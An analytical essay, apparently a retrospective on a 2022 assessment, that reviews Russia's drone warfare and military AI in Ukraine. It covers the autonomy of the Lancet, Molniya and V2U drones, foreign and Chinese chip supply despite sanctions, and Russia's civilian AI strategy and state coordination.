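Russian forces are no longer as slow at targeting as they were in 2023. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects of battlefield air interdiction* finds that Russian drones now disrupt Ukrainian supply routes behind the front, which has helped Russian troops advance. These attacks still depend on communications. The institute's later assessment, *Russia’s quest to intensify the theater-wide battlefield air interdiction campaign*, describes Russian efforts to replace the Starlink satellite service and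 repeat the results of January 2026.

By September 2026, Zvenyhorodskyi had warned, in *In Russia's Long Drone Shadow* (2026), that Moscow could use drones against the rest of Europe on a much larger scale once the fighting in Ukraine pauses.

CNA's 2022 contrast between Ukraine's inventiveness with naval drones and Russia's absence still partly holds. Dickinson (2026) reports in *Ukraine is now a drone superpower* that Ukrainian naval drones recently sank a Russian warship in the Mediterranean. This is evidence of Ukraine's strength, but it does not show how far Russia has developed its own naval drones.

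### Drones that recognise targets

In February 2024, CNAS (2024) noted that both armies claimed to use AI to help drones hit their targets, but thought actual use was probably limited. A year later, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) described the Tyuvik, a Russian drone whose developers say it can complete a strike by itself after an operator has chosen the target. It reportedly navigates using stored maps and image recognition, so jamming satellite navigation or the radio link does not stop it. Ukrainian officials also saw more Russian drones with AI in May 2025, although both sides were having difficulty with the technology.

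Bondar's study covers three drones that differ widely in their independence. The last column applies the American definitions, which depend on who selects the target.

| Drone | Who selects the target | What the software does | US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet | An operator, usually with images from a reconnaissance drone | Refines the final approach when the operator switches it on | Semi-autonomous |
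| Molniya | An operator, who locks on to it through the drone's camera | Follows a moving, high-contrast object, even if the radio link fails | Semi-autonomous |
| V2U, late 2025 version | Apparently the drone | Navigates, searches and chooses what to attack | Autonomous, if this account is right |

The 2022 finding that nobody had identified Russian AI in the war is now out of date, chiefly because of the Molniya. Every version of the drone in mass production has this basic guidance. The software cannot distinguish a tank from a lorry and only keeps the drone pointed at whatever the operator marked. This is modest AI, but it defeats jamming in the last seconds of an attack, and Russia uses it on a large scale. This evidence does not show whether Russia was already using AI unnoticed in the war in 2022.

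The evidence that the V2U, a small loitering munition, chooses its own targets is weaker. Drones that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of contact, so nobody could have steered them after launch. This alone does not prove that they choose targets, since a missile flying to fixed coordinates needs no contact either. But the V2U also carries an Nvidia computer and reportedly runs a neural network that picks out vehicles, buildings and people in its camera images, neither of which such a missile would need.

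Bondar's most striking example is a May 2025 attack in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She takes this as a sign that the drones decided as a group. However, V2Us recovered that June and July still contained mobile-network modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven drones. She also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings, but acknowledges that this is unconfirmed.

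Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which seems about right for the later version. If so, Russia can no longer oppose a treaty by arguing that such weapons do not exist.

She is more sceptical of manufacturers. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, released footage of one hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the Lancet's flight path looked like a human pilot's.

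### Foreign chips and Chinese supply

The experts in Izvestiya were right that Russia could not make enough of its own hardware, but sanctions did not keep foreign chips out of its drones. Bondar identified 705 parts that could support AI in recovered drones: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States account for more than half of the total, including about 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory units. Chinese companies account for less than 9 per cent.

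These figures could easily mislead readers about China's role because they record where a manufacturer has its headquarters, not who sold the part to Russia. Bondar finds that China has become the main channel for restricted chips, with some shipments passing through other countries. The count also leaves out motors and batteries, which in the V2U come from China. CSIS calls the Chinese components in Russian-made Shaheds essential. Chinese supply has been strong, as the CNA analysts expected.

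Bondar lists Huawei's Russian partnerships but says little about when they began, so the list does not show whether the company has reversed its partial withdrawal of 2022.

Technology has also moved from Russia to China. Yurchenko (2026), in *New report tracks how Russia helps China build better drones*, describes an investigation that found Russian designs for rocket-launched drones had probably influenced weapons China unveiled in 2025. Russian wind tunnels also continued to test models for China's largest arms maker after the invasion.

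Sanctions restrict a drone programme less than they restrict AI research. A drone needs a few small, cheap processors of a kind sold worldwide for civilian products. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of powerful data-centre chips, which are easier to track and far more expensive to smuggle. Some still get through, and Bondar cites reporting on shipments through India of advanced servers containing about $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other components.

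### Civilian AI and state control

The judgement that Russia would not catch up with the United States or China in civilian AI has held. Before the invasion Russia had some promising work, including an image generator meant to compete with OpenAI's DALL-E. An anonymous expert close to Sberbank's AI team told RFE/RL (2025) that the country had had a chance to be among the world leaders in that field. This is one person's view, but it fits with what followed. Russia's 2024 AI strategy concentrates on applications and acknowledges the country's limited access to computing power and foreign research. It aims to expand domestic computing capacity almost fourteenfold by 2030.

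Meanwhile, Russian developers adapt publicly downloadable models such as Llama from the United States, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. The 2022 reflection had mentioned open-source software only as a replacement for ordinary business programs. With access to finished models, Russia's weakness in research has mattered less for military purposes than the word "bleak" implied. Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about drone software, but it draws on CSIS analysts and so adds little independent support.

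The effect of emigration is still uncertain. Like CNA, Bondar says the war drove technical specialists abroad but does not say how many. The government wants Russian universities to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022. A target that large suggests a shortage, but Russia may not be able to fill it.

The analysts also expected AI companies to depend more on the state and large corporations, and this was mostly true of the companies in Bondar's study. Volunteers designed the Molniya, but the government paid for its mass production. ZALA Aero has ties to the arms maker Kalashnikov, though it also has civilian customers. Bondar infers that the Lancet's targeting aid comes from software that ZALA sells for inspecting energy infrastructure. Kronshtadt relied on government contracts alone and did worst of the companies.

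It is too early to say whether the MOD's AI department has become as important as the analysts thought it might. Bondar does not mention it, and much of the progress she describes began with volunteers and commercial firms. Efforts to improve coordination have continued at a higher level. In November 2025, Putin complained that existing working groups lacked the authority to spread AI across the country, and called for a national headquarters above the ministries. In February 2026, he created a presidential commission on AI, whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.
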